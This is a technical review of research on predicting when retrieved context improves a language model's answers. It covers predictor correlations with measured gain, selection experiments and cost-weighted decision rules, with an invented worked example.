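A better reader follows the context when it is right and ignores it when it isn't. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) shows how badly an indiscriminate reader can do. A small model, instructed to answer only from the context, declined to answer in all 147 runs when given true but off-topic passages, although it got 83.7% of questions right without context. For example, it could name the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team on its own, but when the retrieved context didn't contain the answer, it replied that it did not have enough information.

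*IRB* (2026) reports that models that already have the right answer tend to keep it when retrieval returns the wrong documents. But in *URAG* (2026), the RAG methods that relied less on retrieved evidence were less accurate on questions the model got wrong without retrieval.

A predictor can't use how much a model knows to infer how closely it will follow context. *RAGStress* (2026) found that closed-book accuracy did not predict how well a model withstood corrupted passages.

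### An invented example

Suppose a predictor could always tell whether the context supports the right answer. How well would it predict gain? In this invented example, the reader model knows the answers to half of the questions, and the context supports the right answer for 60% of the questions in each half.

| Reader | Context | Share of questions | Closed-book accuracy | Accuracy with context | Average gain |
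| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows | Supports | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Knows | Does not support | 20% | 100% | 85% | −0.15 |
| Does not know | Supports | 30% | 0% | 85% | +0.85 |
| Does not know | Does not support | 20% | 0% | 5% | +0.05 |

With a good reader and a fairly good retriever, retrieved context corrects 26.5% of all answers and makes 3% wrong, so accuracy rises from 50% to 73.5%.

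The perfect detector returns 1 for supporting context and 0 otherwise. The average gain is 0.425 in the first case and −0.05 in the second, a difference of 0.475. The correlation between detector and gain is this difference multiplied by the detector's standard deviation and divided by the gain's. Both standard deviations are about 0.49, so the correlation is also about 0.475, and the detector accounts for only 23% of the variance in gain.

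A perfect detector of whether the context supports the answer would give the same value to the 30% of questions where support changes nothing and the 30% where it changes almost everything. A perfect detector of whether the reader knows the answer would do better, at 0.60. The two together would reach 0.83, and the remaining shortfall comes from chance in how the reader responds.

The support detector also gets worse as the reader improves. If the reader knew 80% of the answers and nothing else changed, the detector's correlation would fall to 0.35.

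Dong and colleagues show that a rule for choosing when to retrieve beats retrieving at random at the same rate by exactly the covariance between the rule's decisions and the gain from retrieval. In the example, using context only when it supports the answer gives 75.5% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for using it on a random 60% of questions. Always using context gives 73.5%, so a perfect detector of supporting context improves on that by only two percentage points.

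They also prove that, with no limit on the number of searches, making the best choice for each question beats the better of "always retrieve" and "never retrieve" by the smaller of the repair and spoil rates. This maximum gain is three points in the example. It was 13 points for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, but only two to four points across three question sets where each question came with its own small pool of passages, usually containing the answer. Before building a predictor, a developer can measure both rates on a few hundred graded questions to see whether it could improve accuracy.

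### What each kind of predictor can detect

| Predictor | What the reader knows | What the context says | Whether the reader follows it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-retrieval | Only a guess from the question | Only a guess from collection statistics | No information |
| Post-retrieval | Only a guess from the question | Topical match from scores, more from the text | No information |
| Reader-side | Indirect signs, such as confidence | The full text, as the reader processes it | Some early signs |
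| Post-generation | The closed-book answer | The full text | The change between the two answers |

If a post-generation predictor has both answers and they agree, the gain is zero and there is nothing left to predict.

Reader-side signals are less direct because a model can be confident and wrong. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, give the example of a model that named the wrong film director with low uncertainty. Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), in *Retrieval as a Decision*, state that a threshold on uncertainty works when the average gain from retrieval is zero or negative below it and zero or positive above it. They acknowledge that no such threshold may exist if retrieval helps mainly when the model is confident. This could happen with facts that have changed since training, because a model may confidently recall the outdated version.

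None of these predictors can determine whether a document is true without another source to check it against. An earlier paper, *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2024), illustrates the difficulty. It treats each next-word prediction as a blend of the model's own distribution and that of the retrieved text, and derives the effect of retrieval as a benefit minus a detriment. The benefit is how far the text departs from what the model would predict, and the detriment is how strongly the model resists text that conflicts with its knowledge. Both use the same kind of distance between distributions as the clarity score.

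The first term counts as a benefit only if the text is close to the truth. The disagreement between a mistaken model and a correct document looks much like that between a well-informed model and a false document. The theory can therefore measure the disagreement, but determining whether the model or the document is right requires another source, which could be a second, trusted collection or the reader's own memory on subjects where it is reliable.

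### When to retrieve

The basic decision rule is to retrieve when the expected gain exceeds the penalty for retrieving, measured in the same units. Dado and colleagues use the special case where the penalty is zero, retrieving whenever the predicted gain is positive.

This treats a spoiled answer and a missed improvement as equally bad. In medicine or law, spoiling a right answer may be much worse than failing to improve a wrong one. If a missed improvement costs 1, a spoiled answer costs λ and retrieval costs c, the rule becomes: retrieve when

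P(repaired) − λ × P(spoiled) > c

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) covers the general case of a yes-or-no decision whose two errors are not equally bad. With c = 0, it implies that retrieval is worthwhile when repairs make up more than λ / (λ + 1) of the answers that context changes. That threshold is 50% when a spoiled answer is as bad as a missed repair, 80% when it is four times as bad, and 90% when it is nine times as bad. In the invented example, 90% of the changes are repairs, so always retrieving beats never retrieving until λ reaches almost 9. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, about 53% of the changes were repairs, so never retrieving becomes better once λ passes 1.1.

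When repairing an answer and spoiling one carry different weights, a single predicted gain is also not enough. Suppose context has a 30% chance of repairing the answer to one question and a 10% chance of spoiling it, while for another question the chances are 20% and 0%. Both have an expected gain of +0.20, but with λ = 4 the first is worth −0.10 and the second still +0.20. A predictor for this setting should estimate the two probabilities separately. As Dong and colleagues point out, these probabilities must be calibrated if the decision rule uses a fixed λ, whereas tuning a threshold on graded questions requires only the right ranking.

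*When Retrieval Helps* (2026) describes a cautious retrieval policy for mental-health questions. It scores each question's need for information, coping support and specific detail, and retrieves only above a high threshold or when a safety rule requires it. With these settings, it retrieved for 9.0% of the questions in one set and 7.5% in another. Because the scores estimate need rather than the chance of harm, the policy limits how often bad context reaches the model but does not identify which context is bad.

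Whether to search and whether to use the results are separate decisions. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) applies the standard principle that gathering evidence is worthwhile only when its expected value exceeds its cost. A search is worth more if the system can discard the results. In the invented example, searching adds 23.5 points to closed-book accuracy if the reader always uses the results, and 25.5 if a perfect support detector filters them.

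Finding out what the reader knows also takes time. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, Dong and colleagues estimated 107 milliseconds for a closed-book answer and 132 for retrieving and reading one Wikipedia passage. A system that always writes the closed-book answer first would have to skip retrieval on 81% of questions before it became faster than always retrieving.

Retrieval can also be worth using despite a small loss of accuracy. *MAM-AI* argues that retrieval lets a clinician check each claim against a cited guideline. A developer who values this can subtract that value from the cost c.

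### Guessing what the reader knows

A predictor can guess some of the reader's knowledge from the question alone, though we have so far assumed that it must examine the reader. Without retrieval, models usually answer questions about famous people more accurately than questions about obscure ones, because famous names appear more often in their training text.

Min and colleagues build on this by counting how often the names in a question occur in a training corpus of about 4 trillion tokens and retrieving when the average count is below 1,000. Counts from one model family's corpus also worked for models from other developers. Their system also checks names in the generated sentences, so its results do not show how much checking the question alone contributes.

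Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, tested features such as a subject's Wikipedia page views and the type of question. On six question sets, these features matched methods based on the model's own uncertainty. Combining the two kinds brought no improvement, which suggests that they carry much the same information. But both were far below a perfect choice of when to retrieve. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the system using popularity features retrieved for 92% of questions and scored 49.8%, compared with 49.6% for always retrieving and 60.8% for the perfect choice.

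Rarity is an imperfect guide partly because an obscure subject may be missing from the collection too. Wang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on PopQA, a set of questions about less well-known subjects. The model answered only 20.0% of the questions correctly without retrieval, but its accuracy fell to 14.6% when it always retrieved.

A supervised predictor can learn such patterns without anyone specifying them. Dado and colleagues train their post-retrieval model on 24,000 questions with the measured gains of one reader. The model's only inputs are the question and passages, but it can learn from this training which kinds of question that reader tends to get wrong. This may partly explain why its correlations reached 0.50, while predictors based on the spread or height of retrieval scores stayed at about 0.2 or below.

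In the invented example, a predictor that identifies support perfectly would see its correlation with gain rise from 0.475 to 0.59 if it could also guess from the question, with 75% accuracy, whether the reader knows the answer. The guess would be specific to that reader. Zhang and colleagues found that models did best with passages selected for their own needs and worse with those selected for another model, and that the selected passages overlapped more for models from the same family. A developer who replaces the reader may therefore have to measure the gains again and retrain the predictor.

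## Correlation studies: predicted gain against measured gain

Two research groups, one at the Technion in Israel and one at the University of Glasgow, have run the main tests of how well predictions made before generation correlate with the measured gain from retrieval. They found mostly low correlations for predictors borrowed from search, and higher correlations for predictors trained on measured gains or given access to the reader model.

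### Text completion

Huly, with Carmel and Kurland, published the earliest of these studies at the SIGIR search conference in 2025. In their task, a model continues a piece of text instead of answering a question. The researchers have the true continuation, so they can measure how improbable the model finds it with and without retrieved text. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) × Σ ln p(wᵢ) ]

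Here p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the i-th of the n tokens in the true continuation. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. If retrieved text lowers this to 10, the log-ratio gain is ln(20/10) = 0.69. This target needs no grader, and it avoids the zero scores that make the log ratio infinite or undefined.

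Huly and co-workers designed supervised predictors for text completion that did significantly better than existing predictors from document search. They also used measures of the language model's next-token distribution, which they class as post-generation, although the model computes the distribution for its first token before it writes anything. Combining these measures with the study's post-retrieval predictors gave significantly better predictions than the measures alone, so the retrieved passages carried some information that the model's probabilities did not.

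Tian and colleagues object that a drop in the model's uncertainty is unrelated to whether an answer is correct or relevant. A retrieved passage can lower perplexity just by sharing wording with the continuation. Question-answering results are therefore a better guide to when context misleads the model.

### Search predictors on Natural Questions

Tian and colleagues tested search predictors on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions. They retrieved passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and instructed an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to answer within five words. They used three search methods: BM25, BM25 followed by the neural reranker MonoT5, and the embedding-based retriever E5. With the top two passages in the prompt, the average F1 score was 0.33 with BM25, 0.40 with MonoT5 and 0.48 with E5.

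They tested five predictors one at a time. NQC and BERT-QPP are as described earlier. MaxScore is the score of the top passage. A-Pair-Ratio is a coherence ratio that compares the similarity among the top five of 100 passages with that among the bottom five. Their Dense-QPP measures how small a box can hold the embeddings of the query and its top passages, which is a different method from the noise-based one of the same name. Each cell gives Spearman's correlation with gain, then with the quality of the answer:

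| Predictor | BM25 | BM25 and MonoT5 | E5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NQC | 0.07 / 0.06 | −0.06 / −0.13 | 0.10 / 0.12 |
| MaxScore | 0.15 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.22 | 0.13 / 0.23 |
| Dense-QPP | 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.10 / 0.19 |
| A-Pair-Ratio | 0.16 / 0.14 | 0.01 / −0.05 | 0.19 / 0.25 |
| BERT-QPP | 0.19 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.16 | 0.14 / 0.16 |

The highest correlation with gain is 0.20, and a different predictor is best for each search method. With 3,610 questions, the standard error is about 0.017, so even NQC's correlation of −0.06 with gain under MonoT5 is probably real, though in the wrong direction. A likely reason is that a reranker gives several good passages similar high scores, as with query B in the earlier worked example.

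The paper then combines the predictors using linear regression, with a weight for each one fitted on 8,757 other questions from the same set. Combining the five search predictors gave correlations with gain of 0.21 for BM25, 0.20 for MonoT5 and 0.22 for E5. Adding a reader-side signal, readability formulas and a model that rates a document's general quality raised the best results to 0.24 for both BM25 and MonoT5, but slightly lowered the correlation for E5, to 0.21. The paper marks only the MonoT5 improvement as statistically significant. At a correlation of 0.24, using the prediction to guess which of two questions has the higher gain would be right about 58 times in 100, if predicted and measured gain both followed a bell curve.

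Part of the shortfall comes from ties in the measured gain. F1 scores on five-word answers take few values, and many questions have a gain of exactly zero because the model is right both with and without the context, or wrong both times. A predictor that gives every question a different value cannot match these ties. If 15% of questions had a gain of −1, 60% a gain of 0 and 25% a gain of +1, such a predictor could reach a Spearman correlation of at most √(1 − 0.15³ − 0.60³ − 0.25³) = 0.87, which is still far above 0.24.

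The study also varied the number of passages from two to ten, using E5. The pre-generation predictors became less accurate at predicting both gain and answer quality as the number of passages grew. Typical systems put more than two passages in the prompt, so the figures for two are probably optimistic.

Even with access to the finished answer, predicted gain correlated only weakly with measured gain. Tian and colleagues measured the reader's perplexity on its own answer. This perplexity alone had a correlation of 0.14 to 0.15 with gain, and the best combinations that included it reached 0.25 to 0.26 for gain and 0.37 to 0.40 for answer quality. Perplexity on an answer written with context reflects how confident the reader ended up, but gain also depends on what the reader would have written without the context.

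### Two readers, two retrievers and three question sets

Dado and colleagues ran a larger comparison, first published in April 2026 as *RAG Performance Prediction for Question Answering*. By August they had retitled it and added a selection experiment and a predictor based on the model's internal activations.

Their readers were Falcon3, with 10 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. They retrieved passages with BM25 or E5 and asked questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, a set whose questions require combining several facts. They graded each answer against the reference in three ways:

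- Embedding similarity compares the embeddings of the two answers.
- A cross-encoder, a model that reads both answers together, scores how similar they are in meaning.
- An entailment model estimates the probability that one answer follows logically from the other.

The researchers calculated a correlation for each predictor in each of 36 settings, covering every combination of two readers, two retrievers, three question sets and three graders. For predictors based on retrieval scores, they used validation questions to choose how many results to include.

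Their supervised post-retrieval predictor is a version of BERT that can read long inputs. It takes the question and the five passages as one text, so it can relate any word in the question to any word in the passages, and a final layer outputs one number. The researchers trained it to minimise the squared difference between this number and the measured gain. They trained a similar model that also reads both finished answers, the one written with context and the closed-book one. This second model serves as the benchmark because it only has to judge which of two existing answers is better.

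The table gives the lowest and highest Pearson correlation over the 18 settings for each retriever, from the April version:

| Predictor | With BM25 | With E5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rarity of the rarest query word (maximum IDF) | 0.02 to 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.05 |
| NQC | 0.01 to 0.11 | 0.07 to 0.21 |
| WIG | 0.04 to 0.18 | −0.06 to 0.10 |
| Agreement with a reranked list | 0.15 to 0.31 | 0.07 to 0.18 |
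| Trained model, question and passages | 0.12 to 0.48 | 0.21 to 0.50 |
| Trained model, also both answers | 0.45 to 0.87 | 0.50 to 0.89 |

Word rarity has almost no relationship with gain, especially for E5, which doesn't match words. The highest correlation for word rarity, 0.13, accounts for less than 2% of the variance. Retrieval scores correlate with gain slightly better. When BM25 was the retriever, removing the collection score from NQC's formula raised its correlations to between 0.08 and 0.20, which suggests that the correction, designed for ranking documents, does not suit this task.

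With BM25, the best untrained method that works before generation was comparing the retriever's list with a neural reranker's reordering of it. This method was much weaker with E5, possibly because E5 and the reranker are both neural models and tend to make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement less informative.

The trained model's predictions have a median correlation of 0.35 with measured gain across the 36 settings, which explains 12% of the variance, and the correlation exceeds 0.3 in 25 of them. The model's advantage over score-based methods is large enough to matter but not uniform. With Llama, BM25 and embedding similarity on TriviaQA, the model reached only 0.12, while the comparison with a reranked list reached 0.29.

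### How often context made answers worse

Dado and colleagues found that the distribution of gains peaks near zero and has long tails, with the heavier tail on the positive side. They also report the percentage of questions in each setting for which using the context was the right choice. Subtracting these percentages from 100% suggests that the answer got worse with context for 25% to 56% of questions, depending on the setting.

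These shares are higher than the 13% of answers that context spoiled in Dong and colleagues' TriviaQA test, partly because Dong's team counted only right answers that became wrong. A continuous grader also counts a correct answer whose score drops from 0.861 to 0.860 because it became slightly wordier.

The three graders can even disagree about whether context helps on average. These are the results for Llama on Natural Questions with BM25:

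| Grader | Average closed-book grade | Average grade with context | Share of questions with a negative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding similarity | 0.795 | 0.803 | 53% |
| Cross-encoder | 0.306 | 0.345 | 47% |
| Entailment | 0.439 | 0.329 | 56% |

The answers are the same in all three rows. Context improved the average slightly according to two graders and worsened it considerably according to the third. The entailment grader agreed most closely with exact matching to the reference when the researchers compared graders on Falcon's closed-book answers, so its result deserves some weight.

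A predictor learns to predict gain as its grader measures it. The gains measured by any two graders correlated above 0.67, which the researchers describe as substantial agreement. But at a correlation of 0.7, a predictor that matched one grader's gains perfectly would explain only about half the variance in the other's.

### Measuring the reader before it writes

The retrieved text doesn't show what a particular reader model has already learned, so the next step is to measure the model itself. Three methods do this before generation, each requiring more access and training than the last.

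The simplest is context perplexity, which Tian and colleagues used in their combinations. The reader processes the question followed by the passages, and a program records the probability that the reader gives to each token of the passages. The predictor is the exponential of the average log-probability:

context score = exp[ (1/n) × Σ ln p(cᵢ | question, earlier tokens) ]

Here cᵢ is the i-th of the n tokens in the context. The score omits the usual minus sign so that a higher score means a less surprising context. The reasoning is that the reader has more difficulty using context that surprises it.

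Adding this score to the five search predictors raised the correlation with gain from 0.21 to 0.24 for BM25 but did not improve it for MonoT5 or E5. The correlation with answer quality rose for all three, with the largest increase for BM25, from 0.25 to 0.28. The researchers suggest that the measure separates good contexts from bad ones more clearly when the retriever is weak, because the quality of its results varies more.

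A passage could be surprising because it is irrelevant, contradicts what the language model learned in training, or contains the fact the model lacked, and a single surprise score can't distinguish these cases.

#### Pointwise mutual information

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measure the association between context and question instead. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how probable the reader finds the question after reading the context with how probable it finds the question alone:

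PMI(q, c) = ln [ p(q | c) / p(q) ]

The same quantity equals ln [ p(c | q) / p(c) ], which shows how it differs from context perplexity. PMI divides out how predictable the passage is in general. Suppose we have two invented passages of 100 tokens each, one of standard legal boilerplate and one that discusses the subject of the question in detail:

| | Log-probability alone | Log-probability after the question | Average per token after the question | PMI |
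| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boilerplate | −200 | −199 | −1.99 | 1 |
| Detailed passage | −300 | −280 | −2.80 | 20 |

Context perplexity ranks the boilerplate higher because its wording is easy to predict, while PMI ranks the detailed passage higher because the question makes that passage much more likely.

Liu and colleagues also give an argument for why PMI should track correct answers. Let a be the right answer. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the reader gives it are

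p(a | q, c) / p(not a | q, c) = [ p(q | c, a) / p(q | c, not a) ] × [ p(a | c) / p(not a | c) ]

They make two assumptions. One is that the context already contains the right answer, so stating it separately doesn't change how probable the question is, and p(q | c, a) = p(q | c). The other is that when the reader answers wrongly, the question is independent of the context, so p(q | c, not a) = p(q). The first bracket then becomes p(q | c) / p(q), and taking logarithms gives

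log-odds of the right answer = PMI(q, c) + a term that does not involve the question

The second assumption fails when the context is misleading. A passage that names the wrong winner of an award is closely related to a question about who won it, so PMI is high even though the answer is wrong. The first assumption fails whenever the retriever misses the answer. The derivation therefore covers cases where the right answer is present and the only uncertainty is whether the reader will find it.

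In the Natural Questions experiments, each prompt contained 10, 20 or 30 documents, exactly one of which held the answer. When the researchers moved this document to different positions, PMI and accuracy followed nearly the same U-shaped curve, highest when the document came first or last. They then compared the document orders with the highest and lowest PMI for each question. The high-PMI order gave better accuracy in 17 of 18 combinations of model and number of documents, by 0.2 to 5.1 percentage points. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations, the difference was smaller, and the high-PMI order did worse in 6 of 30 combinations.

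To check whether the pattern depended on memorised text, they repeated the test with random strings as keys and values, asking the model for the value of a given key. The U shape appeared again. They also sorted questions into three equal groups by average PMI, and models tended to be more accurate on the groups with higher PMI.

Using PMI to choose the order of 20 documents improved accuracy by about two to four points on 500 questions. Writing one answer to an ELI5 question took 10 seconds on average, and computing the probabilities for the candidate orders took an extra 0.8 seconds. But Liu and colleagues never compared accuracy with context to closed-book accuracy, so a developer can't tell from their results whether the context was worth including.

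#### The Internal Prober

Dado and colleagues' Internal Prober runs the reader once on the question alone and once with the passages, then combines two estimated grades into a predicted gain. Both runs use the same frozen model, whose original weights don't change during training. Each run has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that training does change. The researchers trained the prober on all three graders together.

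The prober's predictions correlate with measured gain at about 0.35 to 0.61, depending on the setting, and explain 12% to 37% of its variance. The prober did significantly better than the trained model that reads only the question and passages. It also beat, often by a wide margin, a trained model that reads one finished answer and a measure that compares the reader's uncertainty across both finished answers.

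The prober's advantage over the model with one finished answer fits the findings of Tian and colleagues on answer perplexity. Gain is a difference between two grades, so a rough estimate of each can be more useful than full information about one. The prober probably beats the uncertainty measure because it learns from graded examples which internal states precede wrong answers, while the uncertainty measure uses a fixed formula. A likely example is a confidently wrong model, whose output probabilities look certain but whose internal states may still differ from those of a model that knows the answer.

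The yardstick, which uses both finished answers, correlated more strongly, at 0.45 to 0.89. To see how much of this gap comes from writing the answer, the researchers had the reader write the first few tokens of both answers before they took the measurements. They tested this for Falcon with BM25 on TriviaQA. The correlation rose most over the first few tokens and levelled off at around eight tokens, close to the yardstick's correlation.

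The first eight tokens may be most of the answer, though. If each of the prober's passes counts as one generated token, its saving of 82% to 95% implies that answers averaged roughly 6 to 20 tokens. A name like "Kareem Abdul-Jabbar" would fit within eight. The experiment shows that a short factual answer becomes predictable once its first words exist. This is a weaker finding than the same result for an answer several paragraphs long, where the first eight tokens might be only part of an introductory sentence.

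### Reports and search agents

Samuel, Martin and colleagues (*Beyond Relevance*, 2026) tested whether good search results lead to complete long answers, using systems that write reports. Human assessors had listed the facts, called nuggets, that a good report on each topic should contain. Samuel and colleagues measured the share of nuggets that each report covered with a proper citation, and compared it with measures of the retrieved documents' quality.

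They built 15 search systems from five retrievers, each used alone and with each of two rerankers. Each system fed report-writing programs that used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-Researcher ran with either one search query or three, Bullet List wrote ten queries, and a program built with LangGraph searched repeatedly, looking for gaps in what it had found. The table gives Pearson's correlation between search quality and nugget coverage on 19 topics from a TREC task that uses news in Chinese, Persian and Russian. Each data point is one topic paired with one of the 15 search systems.

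| Measure of search quality | One query | Three queries | Ten queries | Repeated search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuggets covered, with less credit for repeats | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Share of nuggets found | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Ordinary relevance (nDCG) | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.02 |

Relevance was almost unrelated to what the report covered, because ten relevant documents can repeat the same fact. On a second TREC task with shorter questions, which a single document can often answer, relevance did almost as well (correlations of 0.29 to 0.35) as nugget coverage (0.32 to 0.44).

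Computing these measures requires labels of which documents contain which nuggets, so they are not predictions. The task with shorter questions had no such labels, so Samuel and colleagues had a language model produce them. When they treated any document with a nugget as relevant, the model's labels had a precision of 69% and a recall of 90% against the human relevance judgments. The measures still show how well QPP could do. Most QPP research has aimed to predict measures of ordinary relevance, and a predictor that did so perfectly for every report topic would still have a correlation of at most 0.14 with the report's coverage.

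Correlations are higher when scores are averaged over topics and whole search systems are compared. Across the 15 systems, the correlation for the measure that gives less credit for repeats was 0.81 for the program that used one query and 0.29 for the program that searched repeatedly. With so few systems, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 0.51 to 0.93 and −0.26 to 0.70, so the evidence for a difference between the two programs is suggestive at best.

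Repeated search may weaken the relationship because the model can write new queries when the first results are poor. For instance, BM25 with a reranker found fewer nuggets than an embedding retriever with the same reranker (0.58 against 0.69 on the measure above), yet the repeated-search program covered slightly more nuggets when it used BM25 (0.56 against 0.53). On a task about writing articles from videos, search systems that covered more nuggets led to articles that covered slightly fewer, with a correlation of −0.58 over ten systems. However, article coverage ranged only from 87% to 91%, so there was little variation to explain.

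*Am I on the Right Track?* (2025), by Tian, Fang and Ganguly, applies QPP to agentic RAG systems such as Search-R1 and R1-Searcher. In these systems, the model writes several queries for each question, often unlike anything a person would type, and the predictor has to score each one.

Gain is also harder to define for an agent because the value of one search depends on the searches that follow it. If an agent's first query returns passages about the wrong person, the agent may notice and search again, losing only time. If it doesn't notice, every later query may be about the wrong person, and a QPP method may score each of those searches highly because the results match the query. To measure the gain from a single search, researchers would have to rerun the agent from that point without the results, possibly many times, because its later steps could differ on each run.

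### How far these correlations apply

The readers in both question-answering studies of gain had 8 to 10 billion parameters, a limitation that Dado and colleagues attribute to hardware. Larger readers can answer more questions without context, which can turn an average gain from context into a loss, as in Dong and colleagues' TriviaQA tests. A predictor trained on a smaller model's gains would recommend context for many questions where context harms a larger model.

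Both studies also retrieved from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which was probably in their readers' training data in some form. It contained no planted false passages and no news from after the readers' training. The studies therefore leave out two of the situations where a prediction would be most valuable: a current document that corrects outdated knowledge, and a false document that contradicts correct knowledge. In a fairly reliable encyclopedia, a close match between question and passage usually means that the passage helps, so a predictor trained on it is unlikely to learn any other rule.

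Gain is easier to measure on short factual questions, since a reference answer can be a name or a date. Advice, explanations and summaries can be partly right, and context can improve one part and damage another, so a single gain score would average these effects.

Dado and colleagues trained a separate text model for each of their 36 settings and tested it on questions from the same set, so their main correlations don't show how a predictor would perform on a different type of question or with a different retriever. They used 30,000 questions per set. To train and tune a predictor for a new combination of reader and retriever, a developer would need measured gains for a similar number, which means generating and grading about 60,000 answers, two per question.

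Measuring gain as a log ratio can also exaggerate differences between wrong answers. Suppose the entailment grader scores an answer 0.001 without context and 0.01 with it. The answer is wrong both times, but its gain is ln 10 = 2.3, more than three times the 0.69 for an answer that improves from 0.5 to 1. During training, a model that predicted zero for both questions would have a squared error eleven times as large on the question with two wrong answers. It would therefore learn to fit meaningless differences between bad answers more than useful differences between mediocre and good ones.

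This probably explains part of the variation in the correlations. In the April results, every correlation above 0.74 came from the embedding-similarity grader, whose narrow range of scores keeps the log ratio small. With the entailment grader, which scored the same answers, the yardstick's correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. Dado and colleagues give a similar explanation. The 0.89 correlation is therefore the best result on the easiest target, and a developer who cares whether answers are correct should give more weight to the lower range.

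## Selection experiments: acting on the prediction

A system that predicts gain has to turn each prediction into a choice, usually whether to put the passages in the prompt. As Hauff showed for query expansion, correlation is a poor guide to how good those choices are. Selection experiments measure the choices directly. Researchers take the graded answers with and without context and compare the average grade under four policies:

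- never use the retrieved context
- always use it
- use it when the predictor recommends it
- use whichever of the two answers got the better grade, a policy known as the oracle

The oracle needs the reference answers, so no real system can follow it, but it sets an upper limit for any predictor. A common measure of success is how much of the distance between always retrieving and the oracle a selector covers:

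share of gap closed = (selector − always) / (oracle − always)

If always retrieving scores 0.796, the oracle 0.813 and the selector 0.801, the selector's share of the oracle's gain over always retrieving is 0.005 / 0.017 = 29%. A share of 0% means the selector did no better than always retrieving, and a negative share means it did worse. Even an excellent predictor would fall short of 100%, because the oracle also benefits from small, unpredictable differences in wording and grading.

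### Using the context or leaving it out

Dado and colleagues turned three of their predictors into selectors that use the context when the predicted gain is positive. They tested each one in the same 36 settings as their correlations. The table gives the lowest and highest share of the gap closed over the 18 settings for each retriever, with the median in brackets:

| Selector | With BM25 | With E5 |
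| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained model, question and passages | 0% to 54% (13%) | −10% to 15% (0%) |
| Internal Prober | 4% to 60% (31%) | −4% to 33% (12%) |
| Trained model, also both answers | 22% to 84% (58%) | −6% to 82% (50%) |

Dado and colleagues conclude that selective retrieval consistently outperforms retrieving for every question. Their results mostly support this with BM25, the weaker retriever, but not with E5 for selectors that work before generation. The selector that reads only the question and passages did no better than always retrieving in 10 of the 18 settings, and did worse in six of those. The Internal Prober, which measures the reader's internal activations, did not improve on always retrieving in five settings, all with Falcon as the reader.

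The correlations did not predict this result. For Falcon on Natural Questions with the entailment grader, the prober's correlation with gain was higher with E5 (0.54) than with BM25 (0.48), but it closed none of the gap with E5 and 30% of it with BM25. A better retriever makes using the context the right choice more often (66% of these questions with E5, compared with 58% with BM25), so a predictor needs higher confidence to justify overriding that default.

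The selectors may be weak partly because they predict the log ratio of the two grades, while the experiment scores them on the average grade. Suppose context is equally likely to raise a grade from 0.5 to 1 or lower it to 0.2. The grade rises by 0.1 on average, so using the context is better. But the average log ratio is (0.69 − 0.92) / 2 = −0.11, so a selector that predicted it perfectly would drop the context.

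The share of the gap closed can also overstate a selector's benefit when always retrieving is a bad policy. For Llama on Natural Questions with BM25 and the entailment grader, the model that reads the question and passages closed 54% of the gap between always retrieving and the oracle, its best result. But in this setting context lowered the average grade from 0.439 to 0.329, and the selector scored 0.442, so it closed only 3% of the gap between never retrieving and the oracle. Its second-best result, 44%, also comes from a setting where never retrieving beat always retrieving.

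Replacing the retriever sometimes helped more than perfect selection could. For Falcon on Natural Questions, always using E5's passages scored higher than an oracle that chose when to use BM25's passages, according to all three graders (0.355 against 0.339 when graded by the cross-encoder). A developer with a weak retriever may therefore gain more from improving it than from predicting when to ignore it.

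In these tests, Dado and colleagues graded each selector with the same measure it had learned to predict, so a selector could do well by learning that measure's quirks. As a check, they used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to regrade the choices for Falcon with BM25 against the reference answers. The Internal Prober closed 24% to 32% of the gap on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and 5% to 8% on HotpotQA. It beat the model that reads both finished answers in eight of nine comparisons, although that model had done much better in the original tests. On HotpotQA, the two-answer model trained on embedding similarity had closed 50% of the gap by its own measure, but −19% by GPT-4o's grades. Dado and colleagues suggest that the prober held up better because it learned from all three measures together. They did not repeat the check with E5, where the prober's gains were smaller.

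### Choosing between wordings of one question

A system can also use a predictor to choose its search query. Arabzadeh and colleagues took 56 information needs from a 2024 TREC task for RAG systems and had GPT-4o reword each one 30 times, using six rewriting methods. Some methods add related terms, and one writes an imaginary document that would answer the question. A predictor scored the original and its 30 rewordings, and the system ran the version with the highest score and gave the top five documents to a reader model. The researchers then measured how many of the facts listed by human assessors the model's answer covered.

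The table shows the average coverage on a scale from 0 to 1. The embedding retriever is a commercial model from the company Cohere.

| How the system chose the version | BM25 | Embedding retriever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the original question | 0.273 | 0.377 |
| Always the best single rewriting method | 0.371 | 0.401 |
| Best pre-retrieval predictor | 0.398 | 0.421 |
| Best post-retrieval predictor | 0.381 | 0.390 |
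| Oracle for ranking quality (nDCG@5) | 0.395 | 0.392 |
| Oracle for answer coverage | 0.511 | 0.533 |

With BM25, picking the version that contained the rarest word raised coverage from 0.273 to 0.398. Choosing the version with the best document ranking, which requires human relevance judgments, did no better. On a stricter score that counts only essential facts, choosing by ranking quality scored lower than the best simple predictor with both retrievers (0.344 against 0.377 with BM25, and 0.354 against 0.392 with embeddings). Samuel and colleagues' findings on reports suggest that this may happen because five relevant documents can all repeat the same fact.

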